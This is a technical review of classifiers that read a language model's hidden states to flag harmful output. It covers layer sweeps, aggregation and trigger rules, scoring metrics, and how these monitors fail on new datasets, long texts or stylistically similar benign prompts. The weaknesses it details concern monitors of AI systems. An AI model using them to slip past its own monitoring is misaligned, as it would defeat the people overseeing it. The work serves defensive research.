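# Do hidden-state monitors of language-model output generalise across layers, harm datasets and models?

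## What does a hidden-state monitor read, and what does it mean for it to generalise?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. For each piece, it computes long lists of numbers that the user never sees. A hidden-state monitor is a small classifier that uses those numbers to flag when the text turns harmful. The usual alternative, a second language model that checks the text, is slower and costs far more. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has put such classifiers into production with its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

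Developers fit a monitor on one model, usually at a single layer, using one set of labelled examples. They then run it on unlabelled text, which may be longer or in a different style, and sometimes the model has changed too. A monitor generalises if it still works under those conditions. It can fail to generalise in several different ways, and telling them apart requires knowing what the classifier receives as input.

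### The hidden state

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that at the start encodes little more than which token it is and where it stands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the same and earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on the one vector alone. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum:

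$$h^{(\text{layer}+1)} = h^{(\text{layer})} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in this form, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, also called an activation. The vector as it runs through the whole stack of layers is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the newest token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again.

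A token's hidden state depends on the token and the text before it, because attention doesn't cover later tokens. The word "mix" therefore has a different hidden state in a cake recipe than in bomb-making instructions, and a classifier can detect that difference.

Every layer's states also have the same number of dimensions, so one can apply weights fitted at layer 21 to a state from layer 30 and get a number, but it is less clear whether that number means anything. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction found at one layer as a direction in the whole stream, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the additive structure preserves information across depth. But addition alone doesn't guarantee this, because a later layer can add the negative of what an earlier layer added.

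### From a probe to a monitor

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states while the model stays frozen. Probes began as a diagnostic tool. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers in the mid-2010s used them to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. They also warn readers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network. This matters for safety work because a hidden state may well contain the information that a text is harmful, while the probe has learned to detect something else that happened to accompany harmful text in the training data.

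*Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026; the title page names only Li and Xue) describes a complete monitor for generated text. It monitors DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model whose weights stay fixed. The monitor is trained on Zhuyi, an in-house Chinese collection of prompts and responses in 49 fine-grained categories. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model (a separate language model trained to label text safe or unsafe), labels each response.

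Li and Xue run each text through the frozen model and take every token's hidden state $h$ after layer 21, where a sweep over layers had shown probe quality levelling off. The simplest probe turns a state into a score with one weight per number plus a constant:

$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

A positive $z$ means "probably part of an unsafe text". In their streaming experiments, Li and Xue replace this linear classifier with a small MLP of 1,024 hidden units, which can also represent curved boundaries. A later automated search, in which a language-model agent edited the training code over 177 trials, produced a blend of four parts MLP to one part linear.

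Training runs into a difficulty with the labels. The guard marks a whole response as unsafe, and nobody marks the words that make it so. Li and Xue let the probe's own scores decide which tokens count:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \,\mathrm{BCE}(\bar z_t, y), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

$y$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows with confidence in the wrong answer. $\bar z_t$ is the token score after pooling, which is either a mean over neighbouring tokens or, in the later version, a selection of the sixteen highest scores. High-scoring tokens get most of the weight, so training mainly raises the few highest scores in an unsafe response and lowers the highest scores in a safe one.

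One response yields hundreds of token scores, and an alarm needs a single decision. The rule that combines them is the aggregation rule. Li and Xue take the maximum, so one sufficiently bad token is enough. They also tried the mean of the three highest scores, which performed nearly as well, and the 90th percentile, which broke down on long responses, where the unsafe passage can be a small fraction of the whole. Kramár and colleagues compare further rules, among them the plain mean over all tokens and an exponential moving average,

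$$E_j = \tfrac12 z_j + \tfrac12 E_{j-1},$$

of which they keep the highest value reached. The average responds more to a run of high scores than to a single spike.

The maximum suits live use because it exceeds a threshold as soon as any token's score does, so a monitor can stop at the first crossing. In Li and Xue's system, a hook inside vLLM, a program for serving language models, passes the layer-21 state to the probe at each decoding step. When the trigger fires, generation stops and only the text up to that point remains. Other trigger rules require several crossings, in total or in a row, or set a higher threshold during the first tokens so that a reasoning model's preliminary thinking doesn't cause false alarms. The default that Li and Xue recommend for production checks every second token, takes the highest score in a window of ten, and fires only after twenty crossings of a threshold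 of 2.0. With settings tuned for their in-house data, the system interrupted about 92% of unsafe sequences within the first fifth of their tokens.

A monitor consists of a probe, an aggregation rule, a trigger rule and a threshold, so two monitors that share a probe can behave very differently.

### Why it costs so little

Most of the computation a monitor needs goes into the hidden states, which the model has to compute anyway to generate text. *AERIC* (2026), which presents a monitor for implicitly harmful dialogue, calls a monitor "same-pass" if each decision uses only quantities already available from the ongoing generation, with no additional run of the base model and no repeated calls to a separate generative guard.

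Li and Xue found that their probe adds 8 MB of weights and about 0.6 billion arithmetic operations per request, while a second eight-billion-parameter model used as a guard takes 14 to 16 GB and between 1.3 and 8 trillion operations. The guard that reads finished responses delays them by roughly half a second, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds for the probe. Individual probe calls take up to 0.6 milliseconds on the hardware they used, so the delay can add up over a long response, but the probe still needs little compute.

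To get this saving, whoever runs the monitor needs access to the model's internals. The probe's weights are also defined in the coordinates of that particular model.

### Prompt states and generated-token states

Before it replies, a model processes the entire input in the prefill pass. Hidden states from that pass are prompt states, and those computed on the reply's tokens as the model generates them are generated-token states. A prompt monitor reads the former and is usually meant to detect harmful requests, which the model may go on to refuse, while an output monitor reads the latter and is usually meant to detect harmful answers.

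Much of the published evidence comes from prompts. Kramár and colleagues study only input monitoring and leave model outputs to future work. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also uses states from the prefill pass, to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in material the model reads. *ForeSight* (2026) uses the hidden states just after the first generated token and tries to predict the label that an external evaluator gives to the finished response. *AERIC* combines the hidden state of the current generated token with a stored summary of the prompt.

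Results for one kind of state may not hold for the other. *TrajGuard*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, reports that in certain layers, hidden states during decoding carry stronger and more consistent signs of risk than the jailbreak prompts themselves, which are written to get around a model's safety training.

Researchers rarely train monitors on hidden states captured during live generation. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) explains, for a probe that detects made-up claims, that the states can be reconstructed from a stored prompt and response by forced decoding, which means feeding the finished text back through the model. If the same model wrote the response, the reconstructed states match what a live monitor would have received, apart from rounding. If the response came from someone else, the model might never produce those states when writing its own text.

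Li and Xue's offline test has this ambiguity. Zhuyi's responses come from "an LLM", and the test feeds complete prompt-and-response pairs to the frozen model. As written, their formulas include every non-padding token, so the offline score uses prompt states as well as response states. Their streaming experiments instead read the states at the decoding steps.

### Scoring a monitor

The table shows eight responses with invented scores, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score is zero or above. The last column shows the same responses after every score has dropped by two, as might happen when the style of the text changes.

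| Response | Truth | Score | Score after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| B | harmful | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| C | harmful | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| D | harmful | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| E | benign | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| F | benign | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| G | benign | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| H | benign | −2.2 | −4.2 |

Recall is the share of harmful examples that trigger the alarm. With the original scores, it is three out of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign examples that trigger the alarm, which is one in four, or 25%. Accuracy is the share of all examples that the monitor classifies correctly, which at this threshold is six out of eight, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are for harmful examples, which is three out of four. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.75 here.

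AUROC is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, so it does not require a threshold. A value of 0.5 means chance and 1.0 means perfect ranking. In the table, the harmful example scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen harmful–benign pairs (C and D both score below E), which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

After the drop, the ranking is the same, so AUROC is still 0.875. But only response A now triggers an alarm, so recall has fallen to 25%, accuracy to 62.5% and F1 to 0.4. A monitor can keep a high AUROC on new data and still be nearly useless at its original threshold. Li and Xue had to move their threshold on an English benchmark largely for this reason.

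Accuracy is also misleading when harm is rare. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Among 100,000 responses, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones but raise 999 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore weight the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks when they set a threshold.

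### Agreement with a guard

All of these figures compare the monitor with a label, and for Li and Xue the label comes from another model, Qwen3Guard. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), that guard was trained on over 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic samples, and votes among several Qwen models supplied labels for the samples that had none. On seven English response benchmarks, the 8B guard averages an F1 of 0.839 against the benchmarks' own labels, even when the more favourable of its two settings is chosen for each benchmark. Its scores range from about 0.70 to 0.94.

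The two settings exist because the guard has a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe gives the guard an F1 of 0.914 on the Aegis benchmark and 0.688 on OpenAI's moderation set. Counting them as safe lowers the Aegis score to 0.760 and raises the OpenAI score to 0.813. I don't think either setting is the correct one, because the datasets use different labelling rules.

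Li and Xue's MLP probe reaches an F1 of 0.941 on Zhuyi's test examples, and the linear probe reaches 0.892. As Li and Xue point out, both numbers measure how well the probe matches the guard's verdicts, so a probe scores higher by copying the guard's mistakes than by avoiding them. On 1,000 English responses with human labels, the guard scored about 0.85 and the probe scored lower.

### What can change between fitting and use

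Moving a monitor to another layer can mean training a new probe there, as Li and Xue did for each layer from 18 to 24, or applying the existing probe's weights to the new layer's hidden states. Success with newly trained probes shows that harm is readable at many layers, but not that one set of weights works at all of them.

A new harm dataset can contain new kinds of harm, familiar harm in disguised text, or labels based on a different policy about what counts as harm. Even within Zhuyi, F1 is close to 1.0 for self-harm and age discrimination but between 0.80 and 0.88 for text that hides its meaning behind homophones or look-alike characters. A new dataset with more disguised text would lower the average F1 even if the probe stayed the same.

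Benign data gets less attention than harmful data, but it can be just as serious a source of error. Kramár and colleagues test their probes on ordinary prompts and on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions such as how a well-known historical breach worked. A linear probe that averages over tokens raised false alarms on 1.05% of the ordinary prompts and 11.41% of the hard negatives. These probes read hidden states from prompts, but an output monitor faces the same problem whenever a model explains something dangerous for a good reason.

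Text length alone can make a monitor fail. The same averaging probe, trained on short prompts, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, because averaging diluted the signal when the attack sat among large amounts of ordinary code. With the exponential moving average, the linear probe missed only 1.73% of the long attacks. But its false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%, because more tokens give a rule that looks for peaks more chances to fire by accident.

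Streaming adds a related difficulty because the monitor has to classify unfinished text. *From Judgment to Interference* reports that moderators trained on complete outputs perform worse on partial ones. A token-level probe avoids part of this problem, since a token's hidden state doesn't depend on the text that follows it. But the probe was still trained on labels for whole responses, and the sentence the label was based on may not have been generated yet.

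Finally, the model can be updated or replaced. Li and Xue trained probes on two other Qwen3 models and saw similar behaviour, though they report no figures. This suggests the training method is repeatable, but since each model got its own probe, it doesn't show whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

Testing on held-out examples from the training dataset involves none of these changes. Li and Xue's 2,444 test examples don't overlap with the training set, but they come from the same collection and were labelled by the same guard, and the probe reads the same layer of the same model. Kramár and colleagues instead chose test sets that all differ in distribution from the training and validation data, which is why their probes' failures are visible. A random split would also hide a shortcut. If the unsafe responses happened to be wordier than the safe ones, a probe that had learned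 only to detect wordiness would do just as well on the test half.

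## At which layers are harmful and benign states easiest to separate?

In most layer sweeps, probes separate harmful from benign text worst in a model's first layers and best somewhere past the middle. The last layer is usually slightly worse than the best one, although in one small model it was the best. How well a layer separates the two also depends on the benign examples, and the same layer can look excellent with one benign set but do no better than chance with another.

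In a layer sweep, researchers train the same kind of probe at each layer and compare the scores. Each layer needs its own probe because different layers can encode the same concept along different directions, a problem that *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises about jailbreak analysis. The paper's tool trains a linear probe at every layer, which puts all the layers on one scale from harmless to harmful.

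### Measuring separation at one layer

The simplest probe needs almost no training. At a given layer, one averages the hidden states of the harmful examples, averages those of the benign examples, and subtracts:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}$$

A new state's score is its dot product with $\delta$, after $\delta$ is scaled to length one. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) applies this method at every layer of several models to records of AI agents at work.

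The length of $\delta$ is a poor measure of separability. Hidden states tend to grow as layers add to the residual stream, so the gap between the classes can grow simply because all the numbers do. The measure $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") corrects for this by dividing the gap between the two mean scores by the standard deviation within a class:

$$d' = \frac{m_{\text{harm}} - m_{\text{benign}}}{\sigma}$$

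If the means are 2 units apart at layer 10, where $\sigma$ is 1, then $d'$ is 2. If they are 10 units apart at layer 30, where $\sigma$ is 10, then $d'$ is 1, and the classes overlap more despite the wider gap.

There is a direct link to AUROC when both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation. Take one harmful and one benign example at random. The difference between their scores is also normally distributed, with mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, because the variances add. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

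$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The same assumptions give the recall at any chosen false-alarm rate.

| $d'$ | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

If scores are normally distributed, a layer with an AUROC of 0.98 misses about a quarter of harmful examples at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a layer with an AUROC of 0.998 misses about a twentieth. This difference is hard to see on a plot of AUROC against depth, where both layers seem to sit on the same plateau. These miss rates are approximate because real scores are rarely exactly normal, especially after a monitor takes the maximum over many tokens.

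Another direction may separate the classes better than $\delta$, because some dimensions of a hidden state vary a lot within each class and a good probe gives them less weight. If both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the dimensions vary together, the linear probe with the highest $d'$ points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Logistic regression can approximate this direction when it has enough examples, and an MLP can also draw curved boundaries. So a layer's separability depends on the kind of probe. Li and Xue write that the unsafe feature is linearly readable by the middle of the network, but they ran their layer sweep with an MLP. At the one layer where they compare the MLP with a linear probe, the linear probe did clearly worse.

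### Why depth makes a difference

A token's vector starts out encoding little more than the token itself, and only attention can add context from the preceding text. Early-layer states have passed through few attention layers, so they hold mostly word-level information. That may be enough to separate harmful examples from benign ones if the two use different words.

By the middle layers, a state combines information from much of the preceding text. Jiao and Anderson's probes do best before the end of the network. They explain this by saying that intermediate layers carry abstract meaning, which later layers turn into a prediction of the next token.

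Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the last layers could reduce a probe's performance without erasing the harm signal. Suppose a middle layer adds a component that marks harm, and no later layer removes it. The later layers still add information about the next word, and some of it will fall along the probe's direction. The class means stay the same distance apart while $\sigma$ grows, so $d'$ falls. A probe trained at the last layer can partly compensate by choosing a direction with less of this noise. That would explain why the drop in $d'$ at the last layer is often small, though none of the sweeps below tests this explanation.

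### Sweeps with trained probes

Jiao and Anderson fitted a linear probe at each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, using data from six benchmarks of agent trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes, rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9% at layer 22, and fell to 79.0% at the last layer.

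That decline of 1.9 points is small, since the 95% confidence interval around the chosen probe's test score also extends 1.9 points either way. Comparing two layers on the same trajectories is, however, more precise than that interval suggests. The sweep is stronger evidence that a long stretch of layers is usable than that layer 22 is special.

In this study, Qwen3-4B reads each finished trajectory in a single pass, and other models wrote at least some of the trajectories. The resulting hidden states therefore differ from both ordinary prompt states and states from live generation. The probe uses either the last token's state or the average over all tokens.

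Li and Xue's sweep is closer to output monitoring, but it also uses complete texts, including the prompt. All of their metrics rose sharply from layer 18 to layer 21, where F1 reached 0.941 and AUROC 0.942. The scores then levelled off, and they describe them as saturated beyond layer 24. A later automated search over probe designs also selected layer 21, but this is weak confirmation because the search was limited to layers 20, 21 and 22.

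The sharp rise mostly disappeared when Li and Xue trained on more data. They retrained the probe from their automated search at each layer from 18 to 24, using about 600,000 examples. All seven layers passed an F1 of 0.97 and the best reached 0.9746, a spread of less than 0.005. Several things had changed at once, including the probe's architecture, and these scores come from the validation set, not the test set. Still, the result suggests that layer 18 did poorly in the first sweep partly because of limited training. Its hidden states may already have contained the information, in a form that took more examples to learn.

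Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, found a different pattern. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, an English dataset with human safety labels. Each classifier transforms the hidden state and labels it unsafe if it crosses either of two flat boundaries. The table shows the classifiers' average accuracy across the categories for three models, at some of the layers tested.

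| Layer | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct (28 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct (32 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B-Base (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.2% | 91.0% | 95.6% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| 16 | 84.7% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 82.8% | 94.9% | 95.6% |
| 24 | 87.5% | 91.0% | 95.1% |
| 28 | 89.0% | 96.4% | 95.1% |
| 30 | – | 98.5% | 93.4% |
| 32 | – | 97.2% | 94.2% |

Uehara and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of layer, with a spread in accuracy of about 8 points between models and about 3 points between layers. But the 3-point figure fits only the base model, whose accuracy varies by 2.8 points across layers. The layer clearly mattered for the two instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Accuracy varies across layers by 7.8 points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and 7.5 points for Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, about as much as the stated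 difference between models.

They also conclude that instruction tuning moves safety information towards later layers, but the evidence for this is thin. The rank correlation between depth and accuracy is strong for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct (0.93), but the comparison doesn't include an untuned version of that model. For Qwen3.5-9B, where both versions are available, the correlation is 0.66 after tuning (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.93) and −0.21 before it (−0.79 to 0.56). These intervals overlap widely, so the data are consistent with either a real difference between the two versions or none.

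Accuracy in the tuned 9B model also varies between layers, falling from 94.9% at layer 20 to 91.0% at layer 24, then rising to 98.5% at layer 30. Each layer has only one figure, with no error bar, and the classifiers start from random boundaries, so part of this variation could come from their training. In the base model, the classifiers reached 95.6% at layer 4, an eighth of the way through the network, and did no better at any later layer, as one would expect if much of the difference between safe and unsafe BeaverTails examples lies in their vocabulary.

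Uehara and colleagues don't state which token they read in the sweep, so these results could describe either prompt states or response states. The monitor they propose for deployment would read the newest token at each generation step.

### Sweeps without a trained probe

Two other studies use a fixed formula to compute a signal from the model's internals, without training a classifier on harm labels. Both measure how well the signal separates harmful from benign prompts at many layers, but neither tests a hidden-state monitor.

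Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, use a technique called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the last layer's state into next-token probabilities. They then compute the entropy of those probabilities,

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

which is high when the probability is spread over many possible tokens $v$. This gives one entropy value for each token position $t$ in the prompt. Their main features describe how the values change along the prompt. Kendall's $\tau$ compares every pair of positions and measures how consistently entropy rises or falls from the earlier to the later one. A simpler feature, which they call monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. The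 direction is downward for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and upward for Gemma-7b.

The tests covered eight evenly spaced layers in each model and six pairs of datasets, formed by combining three sets of harmful requests with two benign sets. Harmful and benign states were easiest to separate between roughly 50% and 85% of the way through the models. At about 69% depth, monotonicity reached an average AUROC of 0.941 for both Llama and Qwen3, and 0.759 for Gemma.

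At the last layer, AUROC for Kendall's $\tau$ fell from 0.796 to 0.458 in Gemma, from 0.798 to 0.718 in Llama, and from 0.752 to 0.743 in Qwen3. Nikolenko and colleagues describe this decline as sharp, but it was sharp only in Gemma. Average entropy showed the opposite pattern, separating harmful and benign states least well in early layers and best at the end. Both features came from the same hidden states and prompts, so the best layer depended on which feature the researchers computed.

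*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the entropy of attention, which is low if most of the attention at a position goes to a few of the tokens read so far and high if it is spread out. The paper averages this entropy over positions and attention heads, and uses the result to distinguish harmful prompts from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Across nine models, AUROC was close to 1.0 over long runs of layers, mostly in the early to middle part of the network. Models of the same family tended to peak at similar relative depths, but no single depth was best for all models.

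The same study contains a rare comparison of layers during live generation. The TERM defence monitors attention entropy as the model writes, and weakens or reverses one layer's contribution when entropy stays well above its level in the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, Dang and colleagues monitored layers 8, 12, 16 and 24 in turn, with the intervention fixed at layer 24. The defence stopped 94–98% of attacks and the model refused 5.6–7.6% of harmless prompts, so the choice among these four layers made little difference. But these figures measure the whole defence, and a strong intervention could compensate for a weak signal.

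### Do the peaks agree?

Expressing a layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth allows comparison between models with different numbers of layers. Li and Xue's model is built on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Some researchers count layers from zero and others from one, which changes the percentage by about three points in a model of that size.

| Study | Model | States read | Best layer | Relative depth |
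|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Xue | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Finished prompt and response | 21, start of a plateau | 58% |
| Jiao and Anderson | Qwen3-4B | Finished agent trajectory | 22 | 61% |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma | Prompt | 22, 25 and 19 | About 69% |
| Uehara and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Not stated | 28 | 100% |
| Uehara and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct | Not stated | 30 | 94% |
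| Uehara and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Not stated | 4 and 20, tied | 13% and 63% |
| Dang and colleagues | Nine models | Prompt | Differs by model | Mostly early to middle |

The first three studies only loosely agree that the best layers lie between about 55% and 70% of the model's depth. Li and Xue found that layer 21 is the start of a plateau lasting to at least layer 24 (67%), not a peak. The best position on average across Nikolenko and colleagues' three models is 69%, but the best position differs between models. The two instruction-tuned models in the BeaverTails study peak at or near the final layer.

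A layer about 60% of the way through the model is a reasonable starting point, but these sweeps don't justify using it without testing it on the model in question. Nearby layers often perform almost as well. In Jiao and Anderson's sweep, even moving to the last layer lowered the score by less than two points.

There is much less evidence for generated-token states. Li and Xue's sweep mixes response states from finished text with prompt states, and they used only layer 21 during live generation. Liu and colleagues observed that certain layers carry stronger signs of risk during decoding than the jailbreak prompts do. This is a reason to repeat the sweep on generated tokens, since the best layer for reading a prompt may not be the best for reading a reply.

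### The benign examples change the curve

A probe separates harmful examples from a particular set of benign ones. If the benign examples are mathematics problems, the probe can succeed by recognising mathematics, and almost any layer contains enough information for that.

Dang and colleagues repeated their sweep on ten models with six pairs of datasets, matching each of three collections of harmful prompts (AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench) with two benign sets (GSM8K and Harmless Instructions). Against GSM8K, most models had broad regions of high AUROC. Against Harmless Instructions, AUROC was lower at many layers, and in several cases it approached or fell below 0.5.

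Both the AUROC values and their pattern across layers changed. With AdvBench as the harmful set and Harmless Instructions as the benign set, AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell through the intermediate layers and recovered later. For Qwen3-14B, it declined over a broad range of later layers. Dang and colleagues monitor layer 12 of 32 in their defence for Llama. The main sweep that informed their choice of layers used GSM8K as its only benign set, and a sweep against ordinary instructions might well have favoured a different layer.

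The entropy study found an even larger effect at a fixed depth. Nikolenko and colleagues replaced their two benign sets with the benign half of JailbreakBench, whose prompts resemble harmful requests in style. Using monotonicity at about 69% depth, they got these average AUROCs:

| Model | Original benign sets | JailbreakBench benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
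| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the benign prompts usually get the higher score. Llama's $d'$, calculated with the normal-distribution formula, fell from about 2.2 to about −0.6, although the harmful prompts, model and layer were unchanged. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their signal reflects how a prompt is constructed rather than whether its meaning is harmful. They acknowledge that prompt length and ambiguous wording affect entropy, and leave a comparison with simple detectors based on length or topic to future work.

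Unlike these fixed formulas, a trained probe can learn to ignore a misleading feature if its training data include suitable benign examples. Without such examples, trained probes have a similar weakness. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe, which reads prompts, raised about eleven times as many false alarms on harmless security questions as on ordinary prompts.

The strictest way to rule out such shortcuts is to compare almost identical examples. Jiao and Anderson did this for unsafe tool use by agents. The two trajectories in each pair have byte-identical messages and final actions, but one lacks some information in the description of the tool that the agent calls. Topic, style and vocabulary therefore barely help a probe tell them apart. At each layer, Jiao and Anderson scored both versions along the difference of class means and counted how often the unsafe version scored higher, which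 would happen 50% of the time by chance.

At the best layers, the probe ranked up to 98% of the pairs correctly in general-purpose models and up to 94% in guard models. The signal peaked in the intermediate layers and declined towards the last one. The guards' own safe-or-unsafe verdicts were at chance or below on the same pairs. As a control, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. The ranking fell to near chance, so the probe was not simply detecting that a description had been shortened.

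These pairs concern tool misuse, and the states come from recorded trajectories. The closest equivalent for a monitor of generated text would be pairs of similarly worded answers on the same subject, only one of which gives real help with causing harm. None of the sweeps above makes that comparison on generated-token states.

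## Why do probes with near-perfect scores fail on harm datasets they were not trained on?

Probes fail on new harm datasets largely because the harmful and benign examples they were trained on differ in more than harm. If every harmful example comes from one collection and every benign example from another, a probe can tell them apart by phrasing, vocabulary or topic, which may not distinguish harmful from benign examples in a third collection. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make this case in detail in *False Sense of Security*. Their experiments are good evidence that a prompt's form strongly affects how a probe classifies it, but weaker evidence that the probes learned nothing about harm, because the experiments mostly count decisions at a fixed threshold. All the probes discussed below read prompt states, so the results apply to output monitors only by analogy.

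### Near-perfect at home, near zero elsewhere

Wang and colleagues use a common method. They run each prompt through the model, take the last token's hidden state after the last layer, and train a support-vector machine (SVM) on these states. An SVM is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. The models are instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combines one malicious dataset with one benign dataset, using up to 500 prompts from each. Accuracy on the 20% of prompts they held out for testing exceeds 98% for every combination.

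They then train probes on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, plus either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and test them on datasets not used in training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, while Dolly contains only harmless ones. The table shows the share of HarmBench and Dolly requests that the probes flagged as malicious, which is recall for HarmBench and the false-alarm rate for Dolly.

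| Model | Trained on BeaverTailsEval: HarmBench flagged | Dolly flagged | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions: HarmBench flagged | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 29.5% | 15.4% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 16.5% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.0% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.5% | 16.0% | 2.0% | 11.0% |
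| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.0% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 5.2% |

On their own data, these probes were right 98.8% to 100% of the time. The Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench, but still correctly classified 94.6% of Dolly as harmless. Recall on AdvBench was also poor, between 0.4% and 43.4%. Larger models didn't help, and in the Gemma and Llama families the probes on the larger model detected less harmful content.

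The model's safety training made little difference either. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca and tested on AdvBench scored 33.1% on the base version of Gemma-3-4b and 34.2% on the instruction-tuned version. The corresponding scores were 46.7% and 41.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 45.7% and 43.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Wang and colleagues write that the instruction-tuned models do marginally better, but their figures show this only for Gemma. Recall also collapsed at the first and middle layers.

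### How far the words alone go

For their first test of what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that makes no use of the language model. Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs in the malicious and the benign training prompts, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new prompt:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{benign}\mid\text{prompt})} = \log\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})} + \sum_w n_w \log\frac{P(w\mid\text{malicious})}{P(w\mid\text{benign})}$$

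Here $n_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the prompt, where $w$ can be a single word or an n-gram (a run of $n$ consecutive words). With single words and consecutive pairs, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% across the dataset combinations and was mostly above 95%.

So vocabulary is nearly enough to separate these datasets. This doesn't show that the probes rely on vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways. The probes also did somewhat better, since 95% accuracy means at least twice as many errors as 98%. The Naive Bayes scores come from test prompts in the training datasets, so they don't show how a word counter would do on HarmBench. Wang and colleagues published a later version of their paper in the Findings of ACL in July 2026. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that this version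 found that word-count classifiers fail on new distributions too.

Other harm datasets have the same weakness. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained a text classifier on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to rare words. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data. A high probe score on data like these is weak evidence that the probe detects more than word choice, unless the probe clearly beats the text classifier.

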